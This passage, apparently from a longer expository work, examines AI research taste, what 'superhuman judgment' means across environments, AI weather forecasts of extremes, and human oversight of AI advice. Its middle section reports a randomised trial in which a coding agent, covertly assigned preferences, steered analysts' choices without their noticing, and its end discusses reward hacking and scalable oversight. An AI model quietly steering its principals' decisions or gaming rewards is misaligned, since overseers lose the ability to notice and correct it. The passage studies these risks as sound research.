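Choosing which experiment to run next takes another kind of judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Each participant, human or AI, described an experiment in words. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. This repeated until the participant had used 40 hours on a single graphics processor or 120 hours had passed.

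Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure was how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach their final score and a model needed 20 to match it, the model was twice as efficient.

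Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would need about 17 hours to match 40 hours of an expert's experiments. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The comparison favoured the humans, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the model's runs but took only the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was clearly better than these experts at this work, but each task had only two or three experts, who may not have included the best in the world.

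Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. A laboratory short of computing would care more about efficiency, while one that wants the best possible result would care more about final scores.

The design offered close to ideal conditions for learning from feedback. Someone else had chosen the problem, everyone used the same coding agent, and experiments ran one at a time. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the practice scores and the final test used data from the same source. Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks harder by withholding the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times.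 The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scoring method, so their efficiency might also have fallen without it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A no-change rule, which repeats the previous experiment's score, had an average scaled error of 0.61. Random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, but they still need to run many experiments to find out what works.

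The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks therefore show that models can combine and adapt known methods very efficiently, but provide little evidence about who would be better at finding new ones.

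TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems are worth solving, and the results of that choice may take years to arrive. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers part of this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model picks the better proposal in each pair, and experienced researchers' preferences count as the right answers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those answers 77 per cent of the time. A model with better judgment than the researchers whose preferences set the answers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

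## Does "superhuman judgment" mean anything without a stated environment?

A forecasting contest has fixed questions and scoring, but a general claim of superhuman judgment comes with neither. Suppose an AI adviser is right 90 per cent of the time in a stable setting and 55 per cent of the time once the setting has changed, while a simple rule is right 70 per cent of the time in both. If *q* is the probability that the setting is stable, the adviser is right with probability

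0.90*q* + 0.55(1 − *q*) = 0.55 + 0.35*q*.

This is more than 0.70 only if *q* is above 0.15/0.35, which is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If the best human experts are right 70 per cent of the time, the adviser is superhuman overall when *q* is above 3/7 and worse than the experts when it is below.

An engineer can estimate the share of flood weeks from old records. Estimating *q* is harder, because a river may get a new dam once in a century, and nobody has a long list of comparable rivers and when each one changed.

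### Four definitions

Someone who calls an adviser "better than the best humans" without naming a setting could mean at least four things. They give different answers in the invented example:

| Meaning of "better" | Adviser | Human experts | Who is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every environment | 90% and 55% | 70% and 70% | Neither |
| On a weighted average | 55% + 35% × *q* | 70% | The adviser, if *q* is above 3/7 |
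| In the worst case | 55% | 70% | The experts |
| In the environments people care about | 90% or 55% | 70% | Depends on whose concerns count |

The first three are standard criteria in decision theory. Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe them in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* and quote Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in a 1967 textbook that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". The best choice usually depends on the state of the world.

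Even a cautious person has more than one way to choose. Leonard Savage thought it too pessimistic to look only at the worst case, and in 1951 he proposed comparing *regret*, the shortfall from the best available option in each setting. The adviser's regret is 0 points in the stable setting and 15 in the changed one, while the experts' regret is 20 and 0. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore choose the adviser, although the experts have the better worst case.

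### Giving every environment the same weight

It might seem fairer to avoid choosing *q* and treat all possible environments as equally likely. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show why this does not work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. Every method of prediction, however clever or silly, gets

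- all three mornings right in one history;
- two right in three histories;
- one right in three histories;
- none right in one history.

If the eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate of 1/2.

The theorem for classification is similar. Suppose there are *m* possible cases, each with one of two labels, and an algorithm learns from fewer than *m* of them. If every way of labelling the cases is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2 on the cases it has not seen. Choosing the method that did best in cross-validation is then no better than choosing the one that did worst.

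The argument depends entirely on the assumption that all histories are equally likely. After two bad breakfasts, the histories NNT and NNN are equally likely, so the past gives no information about the third morning. The same is true after any other two days. Weighting histories equally therefore means assuming that a fair coin decides every breakfast, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Nobody could have superhuman judgment in such a world, because every human and every machine would be right half the time on average.

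The No Free Lunch theorems imply that no method can learn from data alone, without some assumption about which patterns are likely. They do not rule out some methods being better than others in the world we live in. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this as a measure of alignment between an algorithm's assumptions and the problems that actually occur. The closer the alignment, the better the algorithm generalises.

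### Giving simple environments more weight

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a different weighting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it with

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts about a millionth as much. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing else.

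Equal weights on an infinite list of environments cannot add up to a finite total, so Legg and Hutter had to favour some environments over others. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. The no-free-lunch theorems assume equal weights, so they don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure. Dominitz and Manski object that they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones.

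An environment's weight also depends on the programming language used to describe it, or more precisely on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the program. Changing the machine changes K, the length of the shortest such program, by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 30 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

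*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. It describes an environment in which one first action earns the maximum reward forever and the other earns nothing forever. With a suitable reference machine, this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Any agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

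AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, can score close to the lowest possible on a different machine. Any computable way of acting, including doing nothing, scores close to the highest possible on some machine. Pure prediction depends less on the choice of machine, because changing it adds only a limited number of mistakes, whereas an agent that acts can fall into a trap before it has learned anything.

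Defenders of the measure can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. The defenders then have to say which machines are natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but this leaves open how to choose the standard machine. Choosing a machine makes the measure precise, but it is another way of deciding which environments matter.

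### Better everywhere, or never worse

If the list includes all computable environments, no adviser is better than another in every one. Leike and Hutter prove that every way of acting is then *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

To see why, suppose a brilliant agent appears to do at least as well as a foolish one in every environment. The two must act differently at some point. Some environment leads both agents to that point, then gives full reward from then on to any agent that makes the foolish agent's move and no reward to any other. This environment is computable, so it is on the list, and the foolish agent does better in it. The same construction works for any two agents that act differently, so every agent is Pareto optimal.

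Comparing agents by their worst case doesn't help either. The list of environments includes one that never gives any reward, so every agent's worst case is zero and they all tie.

Both definitions become useful again when the list of environments is limited. In Microsoft's diagnostic study, for example, the AI system beat generalist physicians on both hard and typical cases, so it was better in both environments listed. In Go, the worst case among opponents who follow the rules exposed a real weakness.

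The remaining definition limits the list to environments people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a good reason for this limit. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a universally optimal agent that started out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would be much safer, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. This definition is the closest to what people usually mean by "superhuman judgment", but a town and the company that runs an upstream dam may care about different environments. It also doesn't specify how much each environment should count, which matters most for rare events.

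### Record-breaking weather

On average, AI weather models are now about as accurate as the best physics-based models, or more accurate. But people need forecasts most in extreme weather, which contributes little to that average.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether the ranking holds for events more extreme than any in the AI models' training data. They counted a record whenever a place's weather went beyond its previous extreme for that calendar month since 1979. Counting each place and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

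One study compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind, and two of the three did for temperature, at most forecast ranges. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at nearly every range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if something limited how far their forecasts could go beyond it. HRES relies on physical equations, which still apply at temperatures a place has never had before.

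This looks like a clear case of an adviser that is better on average and worse in extremes, but newer work has complicated it. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, show that the result depends on the scoring. A test that looks only at records that occurred does not penalise false alarms. Someone who predicted record heat every day would never miss a record. Their results for 2022 include how often each model forecast a heat record, which works out as follows for every 100 that occurred:

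| Model | Heat records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred. When they used a score that includes false alarms, the AI models generally did better, and HRES did much worse than all of them at longer ranges. Neither score is neutral, because the first ignores false alarms and the second can penalise them three times as heavily as misses of the same size. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the objection to selecting cases by outcome, and found that HRES still did better when they selected cases in which the forecast broke the record.

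The problem arises partly because the models were making different kinds of forecast. Developers usually train AI models like these to keep average error small, so when the outcome is uncertain the models predict near the middle of the possibilities. HRES simulates one way the weather could develop, which may well be extreme. In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Biegert and other colleagues adjusted for this difference by turning each model's forecasts into probabilities. Two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

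*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the mismatch by comparing systems that produce many possible forecasts, which users can turn into probabilities. Three days ahead, the AI systems WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had Brier scores for record heat that were 24 and 21 per cent better than those of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction improved the physics ensemble's Brier score by 14 per cent, but it still scored worse than the AI systems.

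Even the ground truth is uncertain here. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, one with 622,799 heat records and the other with 795,818. Only 317,268 records appeared in both. The AI systems clearly won on the reconstruction that matched their training, but results on the other were mixed. They also did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

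The evidence now favours the best AI systems for record heat, because Wessel and colleagues made a like-for-like comparison and confirmed the result at weather stations. Their study covers only temperature in a single year. There is no comparable test for record wind, and the three AI models that Biegert and colleagues tested missed at least 90 per cent of wind records in 2022, compared with 62 per cent for HRES. Someone planning for storms therefore has less reason to prefer an AI model than someone planning for heatwaves.

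### Choosing what counts as success

So far, "environment" has included the measure of success, but unlike the rest, that part cannot be determined by observation. Meteorologists can investigate how often record heat occurs, but how bad a false alarm is depends on what people value.

The heat-record figures show how this can change a ranking. Suppose a missed record is *c* times as bad as a false alarm. For every 100 records, the total loss is 47*c* + 99 with HRES and 73*c* + 11 with Aurora, so HRES is better if *c* is above about 3.4. A city that opens cooling centres when it expects record heat may lose only some staff time on a false alarm, while a miss could lead to deaths, so it should prefer HRES. A farmer who harvests early at every warning might lose half as much from a false alarm as from a miss, so she should prefer Aurora, even though she has the same weather and forecasts as the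 city.

Legg and Hutter make the goal part of the environment by having each environment supply rewards. They concede that a separate system for goals would be more accurate. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory treats the goal as something people choose before they compare actions. If the goal isn't chosen first, a poor score may only mean that the adviser was pursuing a different one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, argue that language models can appear irrational because people judge them by measures other than those used in training.

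An adviser can leave much of this choice to the user by giving probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of record heat, the city can act and the farmer can wait. A recommendation to open the reservoir's gates does not leave the choice to the user, because it combines a forecast with a judgment about how much a flood matters compared with a water shortage. Forecasting better than any hydrologist would not make the system's judgment of that trade-off better than the town's.

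### The case for an unqualified term

Despite these problems, people routinely use general terms for ability successfully. We call some colleagues good judges without listing the situations we have in mind. There are three good reasons to think "superhuman judgment" could work the same way.

Real environments share structure, unlike the random worlds of the no-free-lunch theorems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, even if nobody specifies the kind in advance. Some direct evidence of shared structure comes from a study by Şimşek, described by Gigerenzer, of 51 data sets from fields including biology, business and medicine. In the median data set, 90 per cent of comparisons met conditions under which a rule that relies on one good cue makes the same choice as a weighted sum of all the cues. This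 structure leaves the weighted sum little room to outperform the simple rule.

In people, ability also tends to carry over between tasks. The psychologist Arthur Jensen described intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". But Legg and Hutter warn that a machine could use special-purpose programs to do well on intelligence tests and be next to useless at other tasks. Current general-purpose models are much broader than such programs, and systems built on them have matched or beaten strong human competitors in forecasting, diagnosis and choosing experiments. Their record is less consistent in trading, where a model's results in shares gave little indication of its results on Polymarket. Researchers therefore need to measure how well ability carries over in machines, rather than assume it carries over as it does in people.

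The best argument that "superhuman judgment" means something without a stated environment is that a capable adviser would recognise each environment and choose a suitable decision rule, including a simple heuristic where that works best. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi discuss a version of this called *metareasoning*, in which a system reasons about how to use its own reasoning. If an AI system knows that take-the-best works well on small samples, it can use that rule. Comparisons between simple rules and complex models would then be weak evidence about the limits of AI, because the AI system could use both.

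This would make a large difference in the invented example. Suppose the adviser can tell whether the setting has changed, and is correct about this 80 per cent of the time in either setting. It uses its own method when the setting seems stable and the simple rule when it does not. Its success rates are now

- in the stable setting: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 per cent;
- in the changed setting: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 67 per cent.

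It beats the simple rule overall if the probability of the stable setting is above 3/19, or about 16 per cent, instead of above 43 per cent. With perfect recognition, it would match the simple rule in the changed setting and do better in the stable one.

### Recognising the environment

An adviser has to judge which environment it is in from limited data. If it first chooses a rule and then applies it, the two steps together are a more complicated decision rule, so the no-free-lunch theorems still apply.

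In particular, the adviser needs some idea of how common changes are. Suppose the setting has changed in only 5 per cent of cases. The adviser will then see correct signs of change in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent of all cases and false signs in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 per cent. When it sees signs of change, the chance that the setting has changed is only 4/23, or about 17 per cent. The chance that the setting is stable is therefore about 83 per cent, well above 3/7, so a good reasoner would ignore the signs and keep using its own method, even though it would then be right only 55 per cent of the time after a real change. If changes were as common as stability, it should respond to the same signs by switching to the simple rule. The adviser may have seen too few changes to estimate how common they are.

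An AI system could estimate the base rate from other rivers, but it would then need evidence about which rivers are similar enough. More knowledge helps at every step. A system that has read about thousands of dams can learn from other people's experience, much as a pretrained model can do well with little local data. It may also read in the news that a company has built a dam upstream, so it would not need to infer this from the river's flow.

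Sometimes, though, the available data fit two environments equally well. Legg and Hutter give an example in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note after every "yes" and loses it after every "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say "yes", but this time the questioner shoots her. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. The intelligent player could not have worked out from the first twelve rounds which game she was in.

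A larger record does not always help either. Dominitz and Manski study *identification problems*, which remain however much data of the same kind people collect. The reservoir manager's record has this problem if it covers only the advice she followed. Suppose that was 70 per cent of the system's recommendations, and 90 per cent of those turned out well. If she had followed all of them, the overall success rate could have been anywhere from

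0.7 × 90 = 63 per cent to 63 + 30 = 93 per cent.

She can narrow this 30-point gap only with a different kind of data, such as the results of some recommendations she would normally reject, or with an assumption about the missing outcomes.

An adviser can create the same problem for itself. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that starts out nearly certain that any departure from its usual policy will lead to permanent disaster. As long as it follows the policy, it sees what it would see if there were no danger, so its belief never changes. Similarly, a reservoir system that was sure the dam wall would crack below a certain water level would never let the water fall that far, so ten years of good results would not correct a mistaken belief.

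The regress stops at an assumption about which environments are possible and how likely they are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is acceptable because a learning method needs a model of the particular problem, not proof that the whole world is orderly. People can then show that the method performs well if the model is right. The manager has much better grounds for assuming that water will keep flowing downhill than for assuming that no one will build upstream.

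Dominitz and Manski think intelligence in decision-making consists mainly of setting out a realistic list of possibilities. They see no sign that current machine learning will make machines better than people at dealing with missing data. This seems too pessimistic as a general prediction about AI advice, because a system that knows far more hydrology than any engineer may think of possibilities the engineer would miss. But they are right that no one, however skilled, can recover the missing outcomes from the same data alone.

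These limits apply to human experts too, and "superhuman" is a comparison, so an AI system can deserve the name if it recognises environments better than the best people do, even if it fails to recognise some. Researchers can test this by changing the setting without warning and recording how quickly the system and the experts notice and how well they respond. But the result could depend on which changes the researchers include, because a system that was quick to notice a new dam might be slow to notice that the company upstream had started to deceive it.

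The unqualified term is therefore reasonable shorthand when the speaker and listener have the same range of situations in mind and the system has outperformed people across that range by a measure they both accept. It is a poor basis for a decision outside that range. The reservoir manager would learn more from being told that, before the company built the dam, the system forecast weekly inflow on this river with a lower average error than the best hydrologists.

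## When experts follow an AI agent's preferences

An adviser that misses a change in its environment can still be safe to use if the person in charge notices the change and overrules the advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the coding and calculation while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Anthropic makes the agent they studied, and all three worked there or in its fellowship programme.

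### Five choices and a coin

The analysts specialised in causal inference, estimating from data whether one thing causes another. Each had data on a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. They spent about an hour using Claude Code, a coding agent, to estimate how much the service helped, then recommended either extending it to all farms or closing it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent.

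Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five choices, each with two defensible options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Productivity levels, adjusted for other differences | Changes in productivity over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
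| How to average | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Close the service | Extend it |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

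The coin flips made it possible to separate influence from agreement. An analyst and an agent may choose the same option because both see good reasons for it. Researchers often separate the two by recording a person's first answer and counting how often they switch when the AI system disagrees, a method that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes. But many of these analysts probably had no first answer to record. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of decisions.

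Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured its rival. If the agent had no influence, the two shares would have been about equal. On the four analytical choices they differed by 72 percentage points, so analysts took the agent's option 86 per cent of the time and the rival option 14 per cent.

On the fifth choice, the recommendation itself, the difference was only 17 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The agent seems to have affected the recommendation mainly through the earlier steps. The coin flips for the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86 per cent figure.

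### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

The analysts may still have been aware of the agent's influence. People often repeat a colleague's convincing argument without naming the colleague. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager who read the justifications would have seen little sign of the agent.

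The agent also changed opinions that analysts had already formed. When an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. In 39 per cent of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The researchers state several limitations. They told the agent to take sides and used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agronomist would probably have had firmer views on how to measure a harvest. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started.

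An ordinary agent may not argue for its preferences so consistently, but it still has them. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

Asking analysts to work without AI would have been a poor remedy. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes rather than 90.

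### Choices that the data cannot settle

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in the usual sense. It was still risky, because some of these choices define the environment. The choice of which farms to assess determines whether the estimate applies to volunteers or to everyone who would receive the service, and the choices of measure and average determine what counts as success.

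Suppose the service raises productivity by 6 per cent on small farms and 1 per cent on large ones. Small farms are 80 per cent of the members but grow only 20 per cent of the crop. The average gain is then

- counting every farm equally: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 per cent;
- weighting by production: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 per cent.

The first figure passes the board's threshold, but the second doesn't. More data could not settle whether the board should care about the typical member or the total harvest. If the agent makes that choice without anyone noticing, its preference replaces the board's, and a reviewer looking for errors won't find any.

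Expertise may help less with such choices than with ordinary mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals taking a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted slower progress to check the agent's work. But in the Anthropic trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Both samples are small, but the difference makes sense because experts can recognise an invalid solution, and neither option in the trial was invalid.

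Shared preferences can also produce misleading agreement. Suppose two teams study the same question with the same agent, and each picks the agent's preferred option 86 per cent of the time. They will agree on any one choice 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four analytical choices about 33 per cent of the time. Two teams choosing at random would agree on all four only 6 per cent of the time. Anyone who treated the teams as independent would greatly overestimate the strength of their agreement as evidence.

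The reservoir manager might be unsure whether to judge the forecaster on all ten years or only on the months since the upstream dam opened. If she lets the system choose all ten years, she accepts the assumption that the river hasn't changed, which she may need to overrule.

### Are two judges better than one?

Many organisations keep a person in charge because they expect the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this expectation with 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with *Hedges' g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

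Combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI system, the combinations did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, they did worse than the AI system alone (*g* = −0.54). Members of the public who used medical chatbots also did worse than the chatbots alone.

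Two tasks from a single study, with the same experimental design and equally accurate AI systems, illustrate the pattern:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This skill mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems the researchers reviewed.

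*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the benefit of AI advice as the value of its information minus a penalty for using it badly. With the hotel reviews, people could have gained 18 points by always following the system. They gained 14, so the penalty was at least 4 points.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Results were better when people and AI systems handled different parts of the task, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

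Neither review shows that human overseers are useless. We can know whether the person or the adviser is better only after testing both, and these experiments mostly show how people perform with an adviser in the environment where researchers tested it. A person who adds errors in ordinary weeks could still be valuable when the environment changes, such as after someone builds a dam.

### When overruling pays

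The hypothetical adviser described earlier was right 90 per cent of the time in a stable setting and 55 per cent of the time after a change. A simple rule was right 70 per cent of the time in both cases. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the setting is stable.

- Always following the adviser gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 55 = 76 per cent.
- Always using the simple rule gives 70 per cent.
- Following the adviser only when the setting is stable gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82 per cent.

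Perfect recognition therefore adds only 6 points to always following. Now suppose that an overseer recognises each setting correctly with probability *d*. She follows the adviser when she thinks the setting is stable and otherwise uses the simple rule. Her success rate is

0.6 × [90*d* + 70(1 − *d*)] + 0.4 × [70*d* + 55(1 − *d*)] = 64 + 18*d* per cent.

This is more than 76 only if *d* is above two thirds. An overseer who is right about the setting 60 per cent of the time does better than chance, but she would get better results by never intervening.

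She may be better at avoiding one kind of mistake than the other. Let *h* be the share of real changes in which she overrules the adviser, and *f* the share of stable cases in which she overrules it by mistake. Each justified intervention raises the chance of success by 15 points, and each mistaken one lowers it by 20. Compared with always following, she gains

0.4 × 15*h* − 0.6 × 20*f* = 6*h* − 12*f* points.

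Overruling the agent helps if the overseer's rate of overruling in changed settings (*h*) is more than twice the rate in stable ones (*f*). Someone who overrules in 65 per cent of changed settings and 35 per cent of stable ones loses 0.3 points, while someone who overrules in 30 per cent of changed settings and 10 per cent of stable ones gains 0.6. An overseer can therefore do better by overruling rarely, and only on strong evidence, even if they miss more of the changes.

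When changes are rare, *d* has to be higher, exceeding 92 per cent if the setting is stable 90 per cent of the time. But the calculation counts every error equally. If a success after a change matters three times as much, as it might when the change brings floods, the simple rule beats always following the agent, even at the original 60 per cent chance of stability. The overseer does better than both once *d* is above 60 per cent.

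All of this assumes the overseer has her own evidence about the setting. If she relies on the adviser's description of it, *d* measures the adviser's ability instead of hers.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. These definitions apply only when there is a right answer, so they don't cover the analysts' choices. On questions that do have a right answer, recent experiments have found a good deal of over-reliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

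Access to advice can also make people overconfident. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments in which Shaw and Nave let 1,372 participants consult an AI assistant on a reasoning test. Faulty advice made participants less accurate than people without an assistant, but consulting the assistant still raised their confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five other experiments, in which participants with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy partly restored their caution. The researchers chose or created unusually bad advice for these tests, so the results don't measure how often people encounter such errors.

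An overseer who reacts by rejecting more advice may do worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI system was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials. They replaced correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and corrected an error in only 9.7 per cent. As a result, their decisions were correct 63.9 per cent of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had always followed the system. Showing them more detail and explanations raised their accuracy because they followed the advice more often, but they became no better at telling good advice from bad.

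Under-reliance on AI advice can be a more common error than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of cases where they had started with the right answer. When two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, it misled them in more than 10 per cent of such cases.

Someone who rejected everything would get full marks on a test of oversight that counted only the errors people catch. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring whether people leave correct output alone. The participants who overrode the 75 per cent adviser rejected 39 per cent of its wrong answers and 28 per cent of its right ones. If those rates stayed the same, their overrides would start to help once the adviser was wrong more than 42 per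 cent of the time. The invented adviser is wrong 10 per cent of the time in the stable setting and 45 per cent after a change, so overriding it at the same rates would do harm in the stable setting and help slightly after the change.

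## Checking advice when nobody knows the right answer

The experiments on overruling AI advice could count right and wrong decisions only because the researchers knew the answers. An overseer with an open question cannot do this. Researchers developed scalable oversight for this situation, but they must test its methods on questions with known answers to measure how often a judge is right. Anyone who then relies on such a method for an open question is assuming that judges will be as accurate in that environment as they were in the tests.

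This *validation gap* matters more because questions with known answers are not a random sample of all questions. People usually know an answer when it was easy to check or when enough time has passed to see the outcome. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a form of debate on maths problems. They consider the most critical open question to be whether it transfers to tasks without checkable answers. A judge can work through a calculation line by line, but may find it much harder to tell a plausible wrong argument about a research plan from a sound one.

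Researchers can partly address this problem by giving hard questions to people who don't know the subject, letting them use an AI system, and scoring their answers against those of experts. This is called *sandwiching*, because the system's ability lies between that of the novices and the experts. It works only for questions the experts can answer.

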